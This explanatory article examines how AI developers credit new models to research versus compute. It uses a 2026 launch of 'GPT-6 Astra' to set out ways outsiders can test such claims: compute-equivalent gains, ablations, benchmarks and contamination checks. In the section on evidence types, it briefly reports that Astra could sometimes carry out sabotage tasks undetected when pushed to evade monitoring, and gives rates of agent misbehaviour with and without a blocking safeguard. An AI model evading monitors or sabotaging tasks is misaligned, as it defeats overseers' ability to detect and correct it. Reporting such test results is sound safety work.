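# How AI developers credit new models to accumulated research, and how outsiders can check

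## What goes into a new model, and what it means to credit research

AI developers often present a new model as the product of accumulated research. For example, OpenAI wrote in *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 launch post for the model, that Astra "brings together years of research and big bets".

Taken loosely, that sentence is almost bound to be true, because every large model draws on years of research, much of it by people outside the company. This would hold even for a model no better than the one before it. The sentence is informative only if it means that the research made a difference. That is, if OpenAI had applied the methods behind an older model, such as Astra's predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, with all of Astra's computing power, the result would have been clearly worse. Such statements are hard to check mostly because they compare an existing model with one that, as far as anyone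 outside knows, nobody built.

### How developers make a model

A model like Astra is a neural network, which is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that together turn an input (such as a question) into an output. A training program sets the weights automatically. It runs the network on an example, measures the error in the output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats the process many times.

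The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field for policymakers, describes the usual stages of building a model. Developers first gather data, much of it from the internet, then delete duplicates and filter out unwanted material. The next stage is pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of data. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but no particular training in being useful.

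Post-training covers the later stages of training, which shape how the model reasons and behaves. Developers may train the model further on selected examples in some domain. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores can reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether code works. Finally, developers run the model through a harness, meaning the software, settings and tools around it.

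Research can improve any of these steps. A better data filter, a network design that learns faster or a more accurate scoring method might each raise the same test result, and readers cannot tell from the result alone which one did. How much each stage contributes also changes over time. Bengio and colleagues report that earlier improvements came largely from bigger pre-training runs, but that in the year or so after January 2025 they came increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when the model is used.

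The final training run, which produces the released model, comes at the end of a much longer process. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list what developers pay for before it: experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training data that AI models generate), tests of which ideas work, and whole models that are never released. They estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, with 9.6% going to final training runs. The shares were 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers whose stock market listings disclosed the totals. These percentages have wide error bars because Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs from assumed chip prices and efficiency. They also measure spending, and the final run's share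 of the actual calculations could be higher because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

Developers run so many experiments partly because results from small models can mislead. The research group Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. So a developer often has to pay for large experiments before it knows whether an idea is worth using. "Years of research" therefore includes years of heavy computing, and crediting a model to research also partly credits compute.

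### Measuring research in units of compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a model's final training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). According to Bengio and colleagues, the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. Research compute is the computing power a developer uses for experiments rather than for the final run. Published figures for "R&D compute" commonly add the two together, as Epoch AI points out about its own numbers for OpenAI.

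Software progress is improvement in algorithms and data that lets a model reach a given capability with less training compute. Many papers call it algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI considers a bit of a misnomer because better data may account for most of the improvement. The definition uses the same idea of efficiency that economists use elsewhere. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability.

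To put a number on a single innovation, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain: the factor by which training compute would have to grow, without the innovation, to match the performance it gives. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out the calculation:

1. Train a model with compute C and the old recipe, and measure its performance.
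2. Do the same with compute C and the innovation.
3. Estimate C′, the compute at which the old recipe would reach the performance measured in step 2.
4. The gain is C′ divided by C.

One of their cases is Toolformer, a fairly small language model that its developers taught to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which was trained with about 20 times as much compute, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, so on those tests tool use was worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. That equivalence doesn't hold in general, because a calculator helps with sums, while extra training compute tends to improve performance on all kinds of tasks. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain holds for a particular benchmark (a standard test) and a particular family of models.

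Compute-equivalent gain also measures how much less compute a new recipe needs to match the old model. If the new recipe reaches the old model's score with a quarter of the compute, its gain is 4x. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from software progress. If the developer also increases the final run to five times the old training compute, the new run has 5 × 4 = 20 times the effective compute of the old one. If the gain stays at 4x for the larger run, the new model should perform about as well as the old recipe would have with 20 times the compute.

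| Model | Training compute | Gain from recipe | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe, old budget | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Old recipe, larger budget | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| New recipe, old budget | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| New recipe, larger budget | 5 | 4 | 20 |

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI asked how much less compute it took to train the models of 2018 than it would have taken to match them by scaling up the methods of 2012. They estimated that the effective compute available to the largest experiments had grown 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018, but could not tell whether hardware or algorithms had contributed more.

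Even in the toy example, how much of the 20x is credited to research depends on the method of counting. If the budget grows first, effective compute rises from 1 to 5, and the new recipe adds the remaining 15. If the recipe comes first, it adds only 3, and the budget adds the remaining 16. A logarithmic scale removes this problem because it turns multiplication into addition. The recipe then covers 46% of the distance from 1 to 20 and the budget 54%, in either order. This is a sensible convention, but it requires knowing both factors, and an outsider usually knows neither.

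### Why credit is hard to assign

When a developer replaces one model with another, the public sees how the old recipe performed with the old budget and how the new recipe performs with a larger one. It doesn't see the old recipe with the larger budget or the new recipe with the old budget. For example, Epoch AI points out that data on released models can't show what would have happened if OpenAI had scaled up GPT-4 tenfold using the techniques of its day. The developer may not know either, because to find out directly it would have to pay for a second full-size run with a recipe it already believes to be worse. It normally has a set of smaller experiments instead.

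With the middle rows missing, it would help to compare two models that differ in only one respect, but successive flagship models rarely do. Bengio and colleagues describe compute, algorithms and data as three inputs that have all grown exponentially in recent years. In Astra's system card, the technical document released at launch, OpenAI attributes the model's better alignment to changes ranging from the mix of pre-training data to the grading in reinforcement learning. A comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore reflects many changes at once.

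The evidence is much better when the inputs move in opposite directions, as they occasionally do. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used to raise training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, but GPT-5 broke the pattern. It probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but, as Bengio and colleagues note, did better on a range of benchmarks. A larger training run cannot explain that improvement, so something in the methods or the data must, though the comparison doesn't show which. It does show that a new generation number is not evidence of a larger training run, so the name GPT-6 Astra is no reason to assume that it is simply a larger model.

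Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, also makes some earlier compute look like software progress. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI discusses, kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from, with 3% of the training compute. The usual accounting makes this look like a huge gain in efficiency because it leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, without which there would have been nothing to distil.

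The factors are also not independent, so there may be no fixed amount of credit to divide. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C), where the new algorithm with compute C/f(C) matches the old one with compute C. The toy example works as written if f is constant, but if f rises with C, the innovation is scale-dependent. The paper's main example is the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, which it compares with an older design, the LSTM. Epoch AI reads the gain off the paper's results as 6.3x at 10^15 FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10^16. The increase from 6.3x to 26x took both the invention of the transformer and someone to pay for the larger run, so a percentage split between them would be somewhat arbitrary.

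The gains from different innovations also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they studied, the joint gain was 7.9x, compared with the 21.7x expected from multiplying the separate gains. A developer that measured each idea alone and reported every figure honestly could still greatly overstate the model's total gain.

Attempts to divide the credit give different answers for different models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes 88% of GPT-4.5's benchmark performance to scale, but finds that shared progress and company-specific methods matter much more for models that reach lower scores with less compute. GPT-5 later beat GPT-4.5, probably with less training compute, so a finding that scale explains one frontier model's performance may not hold for the next.

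### Why the answer matters for forecasts

Compute requires money, chips and electricity, and a shortage of any of them could slow its growth. That would slow AI progress too if most progress comes from compute, but it might not if most comes from ideas. Bengio and colleagues make the related point that if investment in larger training runs fell, further gains would have to come more from algorithms.

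A slowdown in compute also slows algorithmic progress if developing new ideas requires compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this case in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. In their model, time horizon depends on the product of training compute and an algorithmic multiplier, which grows with the compute that developers spend on experiments. A compute slowdown therefore reduces capability growth through both smaller final training runs and slower research. If training and research compute grow in step, halving their growth rate also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, the model delays the arrival of a one-month time horizon from 2029 to 2033. This result assumes that experiments, not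 researchers' labour (human or AI), limit research. Adding labour as a second input weakens the effect of a compute slowdown on research, unless the supply of labour slows too.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, offers evidence against a tight link between compute and algorithmic innovation. Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in two well-documented models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute it took to develop each innovation. Half of them could have been developed under a cap as strict as eight high-end chips. This supports the view that new ideas need little compute, but the support is limited. Among the innovations that did use significant resources, compute requirements doubled every year, and inventing a technique on eight chips doesn't show that it will hold up in a final training run.

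Forecasts of what happens once AI systems do much of the research depend especially heavily on the answer. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulated whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human staff. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. That share was 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten.

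## Turning a developer's statement into claims that can be checked

OpenAI's sentence about Astra also names three areas for the research and the bets: pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model act as its developer and users intend). Later in the post, OpenAI calls Astra's alignment work "the latest product of our long-running research program". In *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter post published with the launch, OpenAI adds a few details, such as linking Astra's greater resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's rules) to "new robustness safety training techniques". OpenAI doesn't say in either post when the research was done or how much of the improvement came from each area.

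OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had been more definite about an earlier model, GPT-5.5, code-named Spud. In an April 2026 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he described Spud as a new base model on which OpenAI would build further improvements, and spoke of "maybe two years worth of research that is coming to fruition". Five months later the company credited Astra to "years of research", which may be largely the same years. If Astra is built on Spud, a reader who adds the two statements together counts Spud's two years twice. When asked in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* whether Astra was a new pre-train, Brockman replied that OpenAI was not talking about "internal details and architectures".

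OpenAI doesn't identify the "big bets" either. One candidate is its decision to stop offering video generation. Brockman told Kantrowitz that the Sora video models belong to a different branch of technology from the GPT series, and that OpenAI lacked the computing power to pursue both. OpenAI gave up a product, and Brockman explained why months before Astra came out, so this decision is better evidence of a bet than a decision that a company calls a bet only after it has succeeded. Launch posts rarely list the bets that failed, so readers can't tell whether the successful ones reflect good judgement or luck.

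Google and Anthropic were less explicit about causes when they presented their own recent models. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Google's model as "our next era of frontier intelligence", which claims progress without saying what caused it. Google credited research more directly in *Gemma 4*, the launch announcement for a family of smaller models with downloadable weights, which describes them as "Built from the same world-class research and technology as Gemini 3". Anthropic opened *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) with "We've upgraded Claude Fable and Claude Mythos", then listed things the models had done, such as formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, has a benchmark table and a list of uses but does not explain how Anthropic built the model. An "upgrade" could mean more training of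 the same weights or a new model under an old name. Anthropic's wording gives outsiders less to check than OpenAI's because it makes no claim about what caused the gain.

### Four readings of the same sentence

A statement like OpenAI's can be read in at least four ways, and they need different evidence.

The weakest reading, descent of ideas, is that the model uses results of earlier research. For example, Google's *Be in the know of what’s next*, a page promoting the company's Gemini podcast, describes an episode about "the path from DeepMind's early reinforcement learning work to Gemini". Finding one method in the new model that came from the older work is enough to establish descent of ideas, so this reading is nearly always true.

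A model's lineage consists of the earlier models whose weights or outputs went into it, not the earlier ideas it draws on. Google credits Gemma 4 to the same research as Gemini 3, but states in its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), prepared under EU rules, that Gemma 4 is "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". Both statements can be true, because Google could have reused its methods while training new weights from scratch. The second statement doesn't rule out all lineage, since a model with new weights can still learn from an older model's outputs.

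Two models can also share their entire lineage with little new research between them. Anthropic states that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Someone who knew only the two names might credit research for any difference in their scores.

The causal-share reading is that research produced a certain share of the gain. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, that share is log g / log(g × b), where g is the new recipe's compute-equivalent gain and b is the factor by which training compute grew. It was 46% in the toy example, where g was 4 and b was 5. OpenAI's launch post contains neither number for Astra, and the phrase "years of research" is consistent with a share of 10% or 90%.

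Finally, the sentence might mean that the gain would not have happened without the developer's own research. Testing this claim of necessity requires comparing the new recipe with the best one the developer could have put together from papers, open models and other people's ideas, rather than with the developer's old recipe, as the causal share does. Suppose, in the toy example, that public sources would have supplied a recipe with a gain of 3x instead of the developer's 4x. The developer's own research then contributed a factor of 4/3, which is about 21% of the recipe's gain and just under 10% of the whole 20x improvement. Research in the broad sense still accounts for 46% of the whole improvement.

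The transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017, is the clearest case of research that caused much of an improvement without being necessary for it. A large part of any current model's advantage over the language models of 2016 therefore comes from research that most developers did not do themselves.

A method can also be necessary without having a causal share. A very large training run might never finish without a method that keeps it going when chips fail. But that method makes the model no better at a given amount of training compute, so its compute-equivalent gain is 1x. Brockman told Kantrowitz that most of the previous 18 months had gone into this kind of work, on OpenAI's chip infrastructure and on software for scaling up training. If that work counts as part of the "years of research", an outsider would count some of what OpenAI calls research as extra compute.

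Rivals' results provide some evidence about whether OpenAI's research was necessary for a gain, but less than they might seem to. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, OpenAI reports 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 41.4% for Astra. About two months after Astra's launch, Anthropic listed 51.4% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Other companies could evidently match Astra's level on this test. But those companies do a lot of research of their own and may have learned something from Astra, so their scores don't show that OpenAI could have skipped its research and got the same result. In a field this competitive, the question is often when a gain would have arrived without the developer's research. A claim that OpenAI's research brought the gain forward by three months would be more plausible than a claim that nobody else could have produced it.

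### What each kind of evidence is worth

The kinds of evidence developers offer differ in how much they help an outsider test a causal claim. The prose in launch announcements helps least, because it is easy to write and usually too vague for any result to contradict.

Interviews are a little better because the interviewer can ask a follow-up question, as Stratechery did, and they sometimes produce a specific story. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had fallen behind on real-world programming because its models had mostly seen tidy competition problems, and that around mid-2025 a team began collecting data and building training environments to fix this. An outsider could compare that date with OpenAI's scores on real-world and competition coding tasks. If the real-world scores started to catch up before the new data could have reached a model, that would count against Brockman's account.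 The account is also an executive's recollection, given in an interview that promoted coming products.

Benchmark tables are even more useful, but they measure a gain without identifying its cause, and one number can combine several causes. OpenAI reports that Astra completes computer tasks 1.9 times as fast as the existing GPT-5.6 Sol product on the Mind2Web benchmark. The company updated the harness of its Codex agent at the same time, and the 1.9x figure covers both changes, so nobody can tell from it how much of the speedup came from the model.

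System cards and safety reports go into more detail than launch posts, though mostly about risk. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about one page to model training and about ten to the risk of misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Safety documents are valuable partly because they include unwelcome results, which are more credible than favourable ones. In its safety overview, OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In tests that pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI also presents Astra as its most aligned model and credits a long research programme for that. The decline in monitorability doesn't show that this credit is wrong, but a fair account of what the research produced would include the decline.

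Research papers rank higher because they describe a method in enough detail for other people to try it. But a paper usually can't show whether a developer used the method in a particular commercial model, or whether the method still worked at that model's scale.

An ablation is an experiment that removes or reverts one component of a training recipe to measure what it contributes. It is the best evidence a developer can publish about what caused a model's improvement, short of letting others repeat the training. DeepSeek published several ablations in its 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model (one whose weights, or parameters, anyone can download). One tested multi-token prediction, in which the model learns to predict an additional token (a word or piece of a word) beyond the next one. DeepSeek trained a model with 228.7 billion parameters on 540 billion tokens, once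 with the method and once without, using the same data. The method raised the score from 44.5 to 53.7 on HumanEval, a programming test, and from 72.3 to 74.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but lowered it from 67.5 to 66.6 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

These numbers support a much narrower claim than "years of research", but one that is easier to check. They concern one named method and include a test on which it didn't help, and another laboratory could repeat the experiment in some form. However, DeepSeek chose which ablations to publish. It also trained the final model on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 27 times as much data as in this experiment, and the benefit could have grown or shrunk with the additional data.

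Astra's launch post has no comparable breakdown of its training, but it includes a small experiment with a similar structure. OpenAI measured how often its models misbehaved on a set of computer-use tasks with and without Auto-review, a separate safeguard that can block an agent's actions.

| Model | Misbehaviour without Auto-review | Misbehaviour with Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
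| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

The experiment covers all four combinations of model and safeguard. Outsiders lack a comparable set of results when they try to separate research from scale. Replacing Sol with Astra cuts the rate by a factor of about 9, and adding Auto-review to Sol cuts it by a factor of about 5. If the two effects were independent, together they would cut it by a factor of about 47. The actual factor is about 12, so the new model and the safeguard largely prevent the same failures. The experiment separates the effect of the model from that of the safeguard, but it can't separate the effect of better alignment research from that of a more capable model or a larger training run.

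Open weights, data and training code together are the strongest evidence, because outsiders can then run their own ablations instead of relying on those the developer selected. Weights alone let researchers look for signs of lineage and test the model under a harness of their choice. They are much less useful for ablations, because researchers can't repeat a training run with one component removed unless they know what the other components were. The ranking of evidence also depends on the claim. For claims about lineage, downloadable weights are better evidence than ablations.

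### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of this information companies make public. Published in December 2025, it was the third edition of an annual index. Its 100 indicators are questions about disclosure. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, 30 the model itself and its release, and 36 its use and effects. The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their own practices and scored 13. Six of the 13, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, did not submit a report, so the researchers compiled the information themselves. Companies could then respond and improve their disclosures.

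The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36, and OpenAI's score had fallen 14 points in a year. The most opaque topics included training data, training compute, how people use the models, and what effects the models have.

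The drop from 58 to 40 probably overstates how much companies changed, because the team rewrote the indicators and added new companies. But some of the decline is real. Wan and colleagues note that AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10^23 FLOP) but not in 2025. Companies that release open weights are not necessarily open in other ways. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release weights, but they averaged 30 on the index, below the overall mean.

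Several indicators correspond closely to the readings of the Astra sentence. One covers lineage, meaning whether the developer discloses the models from which the new one derives. Two others cover the compute used in the final training run and the total including experiments, which an outsider would need to estimate causal share. Another covers whether the developer measures the overlap between its training data and the tests it reports. No company disclosed this adequately, so outsiders can't rule out that part of a reported gain came from a model having seen the test material.

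None of the 100 indicators covers how much each change in the recipe contributed to a model's capabilities. The nearest one covers the effect of measures that developers add during post-training to reduce risks. A company could therefore get a perfect score without publishing a single capability ablation, although it would have released enough code and information about its data for others to attempt one if they could pay for the compute. The index also covers models from before Astra, and it measures whether companies disclose information, not whether that information is accurate. But it shows that the missing information about Astra is normal for the industry, so an outsider shouldn't treat OpenAI's silence on a point as a sign that the answer would be embarrassing.

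### The Astra sentence, claim by claim

The table below includes claims OpenAI makes outright and stronger ones a reader might infer from its sentence. OpenAI does not say in that sentence that Astra descends from earlier models, that research caused most of the gain, or that nobody could have achieved the gain without OpenAI's research. Almost no finding could overturn the most secure claims.

| Claim | Evidence available | What would count against it |
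|---|---|---|
| Astra uses results of earlier research (descent of ideas) | OpenAI names three areas of research and some changes within them | Almost nothing, since even an unchanged recipe rests on earlier research |
| The research took years | Brockman's estimate of about two years for Spud, with an unknown overlap | Project records that date the methods behind the gain to the last few months |
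| "Big bets" paid off | OpenAI gave up video generation to concentrate on GPT models before Astra's launch | Evidence that the gain came from routine work, or that similar bets mostly failed |
| New pre-training research improved Astra over Sol | OpenAI's general statement; Brockman would not discuss whether Astra is a new pre-train | Proof that Astra and Sol share the same base model |
| New reinforcement learning research improved Astra over Sol | OpenAI's general statement and higher scores, which have several possible causes | An ablation in which Sol's methods do equally well with the same compute |
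| Alignment research made Astra behave better | Less misbehaviour in OpenAI's tests, but reasoning that is harder to monitor | Independent tests that find no improvement, or an equal improvement from Sol's alignment training on a more capable model |
| OpenAI built Astra from earlier models (lineage) | No statement in the launch post | Training records showing new weights and no use of older models' outputs |
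| Research caused most of the gain (causal share) | No figure for Astra's training compute or for the gain from its recipe | A run with Sol's recipe and Astra's budget that performs nearly as well as Astra |
| The gain required OpenAI's own research (necessity) | No direct evidence; rivals soon passed Astra on some tests, using research of their own | A model that matches Astra using only public methods and a similar budget |

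## Checking that the new model is better, and by how much

Any claim about what caused an improvement assumes that there was one. OpenAI's launch post lists 33 capability results for both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra leads in all 33, by 0.3 to 92 points, with a median lead of 6.9. Astra is very likely better than Sol at most things, but the range is wide enough that selected results could make the gain look either trivial or enormous.

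A fair comparison takes five steps:

1. Choose two models and record exactly which versions they are.
2. Run both in the same harness, with the same thinking budget (the computing a model may spend on working out an answer).
3. Use tests that are newer than both models' training data.
4. Prefer results from testers who built neither model.
5. Combine many tests, ideally chosen before anyone has seen the scores.

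Sol is the obvious model to compare with Astra, since it was OpenAI's previous flagship and came out eight weeks earlier, on 9 July 2026. Readers could still confuse two versions of Sol. OpenAI notes that its table uses the one that developers and Codex users get, which differs slightly from the one in ChatGPT's chat window.

### Why the gains range so widely

These nine results from OpenAI's table cover the whole range:

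| Test | Subject | Sol | Astra | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.1.1 | Weighted average of other tests | 60.9 | 61.2 | 0.3 |
| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 59.9 | 60.3 | 0.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 94.6 | 96.0 | 1.4 |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 72.7 | 74.1 | 1.4 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 65.7 | 72.6 | 6.9 |
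| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 83.0 | 97.6 | 14.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 37.3 | 57.9 | 20.6 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific command-line tasks | 22.4 | 64.6 | 42.2 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar interactive puzzles | 7.8 | 99.9 | 92.1 |

Part of the explanation is saturation, meaning that models already get nearly everything right and have little room to improve. Sol scored 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, so no successor could gain more than 5.4 points. The real ceiling may be lower, because benchmarks contain mistakes. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* puts the error rate in the first version of FrontierMath at 43% for the easier tiers and 40% for Tier 4.

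A rough correction for saturation is to calculate the share of the old model's failures that the new one eliminates. Astra cut the failure rate on GPQA Diamond from 5.4% to 4.0%, a reduction of about a quarter, and on Terminal-Bench Science from 77.6% to 35.4%, a reduction of just over half. The Terminal-Bench Science gain is about twice as large by this measure, but about thirty times as large in raw percentage points.

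Saturation can't explain the result on LifeSciBench, where Sol had 40 points left to gain and Astra gained 0.4. A likelier reason is that OpenAI trained Astra harder on some kinds of work than on others. Astra's huge gain on Terminal-Bench Science came on tasks done by typing commands into a computer, and it also did far better than Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which covers command-line work in general. It gained at most 4.8 points on any of OpenAI's three tests of biology and drug chemistry. That pattern looks more like progress in command-line work than in scientific knowledge.

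OpenAI confirms that it targeted some areas, though it doesn't mention the command line. It credits Astra with "targeted training for professional environments", and according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), experienced professionals created training data that represents real knowledge work. This is legitimate and gives people who want that work done a better model, but gains on tests that resemble the training are weaker evidence of improvement elsewhere. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compares the coding and science scores of 34 models and finds a correlation of 0.72. At that correlation, a model's coding score predicts its science score only to within about 16 points either way.

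The remaining reason is the choice of tests. The Intelligence Index, published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers, shows how much this choice matters. The blogger Willison (2026) recorded that the index rated Astra and Sol equal at 61 on launch day. The next day Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2, which dropped GPQA Diamond as saturated, added two tests of office work and doubled the weight of private tests to 40%. This version put Astra 4 points ahead. Version 4.3 then switched to harder command-line tasks and added a new test of business workflows. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows that the lead was 6 points, 53 to 47, by 9 September.

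The measured gain went from nothing to 6 points in six days because the tests changed. Artificial Analysis says it had been planning a new version for months and had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches. Dropping a saturated test is also reasonable. Still, a tester who revises an index after seeing a new model's results can't easily show that those results didn't influence the revision.

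Two of the index's 11 components also account for around two-thirds of Astra's 6-point lead. Astra led by 19.2 points on Artificial Analysis's run of Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has a weight of 10% in the index, so that test contributes about 1.9 points. Astra's hallucination rate (roughly, how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should admit that it doesn't know) was 51%, against 92% for Sol. At a weight of 5%, that adds about 2 points.

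Scores from different versions of an index are not comparable. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026), published in July, gave Sol a score of 59. Comparing that with Astra's 53 in September, which came from a different version of the index, would seem to show that OpenAI's models had got worse.

### The harness and the thinking budget

The largest gain in OpenAI's table, on ARC-AGI-3, is one of the hardest to interpret. OpenAI ran Astra in OpenAI's own harness, which changes two settings "to better match real-world performance". It reports no such change for Sol. It says the changes do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

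A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one, so the adapted setup added about 30 points for this model. These results come from ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, and are quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). If the setup added as much for the original Astra, about 62 of the 92 points would remain, which is still an enormous gain. But the effect could easily differ between models, and Sol might also have gained from the same settings.

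Which harness to use depends on the question. Someone choosing a product should want to see each model in the harness its developer supplies. To find out what training achieved, it is better to hold the harness fixed, as Artificial Analysis did when it ran Terminal-Bench 4.0 on both models in each of two harnesses. In the harness for its Intelligence Index, Astra scored 59% and Sol 40%. In OpenAI's Codex, both scored 3 points lower, at 56% and 37%, so the gap was still 19 points.

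Small differences in instructions can also affect scores. On FrontierCode, a programming test, OpenAI gave Astra an extra message with instructions that included avoiding unnecessary complexity and following the conventions of the existing code. OpenAI says it did not optimise the message for the test. But it mentions the message only for Astra, so the gains of 3.9 and 5.8 points on the two versions of FrontierCode may be partly due to the message.

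The thinking budget can have a bigger effect than the change of model. On one version of the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives Astra 57 at maximum effort and 43 at low effort. That 14-point range is more than twice Astra's lead over Sol on version 4.3. Amin gives an example from an earlier model, GPT-5.4. When it had more computing to think with, but the same weights, its science score rose by 7.8 points relative to what its coding score would predict.

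OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort setting. This fairly compares the most each model can do, but it doesn't hold the budget fixed. Using the same setting for both wouldn't either, because the settings don't correspond to a fixed amount of work. Artificial Analysis found that, at maximum effort in the coding tests, Astra used a third as many tokens per task as Sol. It still cost about 15% more, because OpenAI charges two and a half times as much per token.

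A score is more informative when reported with the resources used to achieve it. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 in roughly 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% in roughly 75 minutes. Astra took about half as long, so extra time cannot explain its higher score.

### Comparing the dates of the test and the training data

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions, their answers or close copies of them. A contaminated model may recall an answer it could not have worked out. Outsiders can rarely search a developer's training data, but they can check whether the test questions were written after that data was collected, in which case the model can't have memorised them.

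OpenAI used this approach for cybersecurity. ExploitBench, its main test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, uses older flaws that Astra's training data might have covered. OpenAI therefore built another version using flaws from June to August 2026. It contains 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, from 13 releases.

| Test | Sol | Astra |
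|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | 5.5% (11.5% with fewer limits) | 39.0% |

Both models did much worse on the recent flaws. Contamination of the older test could explain the drop, but so could the recent flaws being harder, and OpenAI warns that some of them may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules. Astra still did better than the other model, which matters more for comparing the two.

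The size of that lead is less certain. OpenAI explains in a footnote that Sol's score was 5.5% because of a limit of 300 turns (rounds of action by the model), and that Sol reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra's success rate is about seven times Sol's using the first figure, but about 3.4 times using the second.

The collection of Astra's training data overlaps with the period covered by the test more than the test's name suggests. OpenAI says it last collected training data for Astra on 6 August 2026, more than two months after that period began, so the data could include a write-up of a flaw from June or July. This is less likely because OpenAI's web crawl ended around May, but the company also trains on data from partners, contractors and users, and doesn't give separate dates for those.

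The overlap weakens the check, but it doesn't show that contamination occurred. During the test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported, which is some evidence that it was not just recalling published attacks. OpenAI could strengthen the result by publishing separate scores for flaws that became public after 6 August, though with only 20 flaws in total, that group might be too small to be very informative.

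The right cut-off is the newer model's. Sol came out on 9 July, so it can't have trained on anything from later that month, but Astra could have. Contamination from that period would raise only Astra's score and make the gain look bigger than it was. If both models had seen the same questions, both scores would be too high, but the difference between their scores would be less distorted.

Tests with private questions or answers are also harder for a developer to train on, whether deliberately or by accident. Artificial Analysis raised the weight of these tests to 45% in version 4.3 of its index. But outsiders can't check private questions for errors, so they have to trust the tester.

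### What outside testers found

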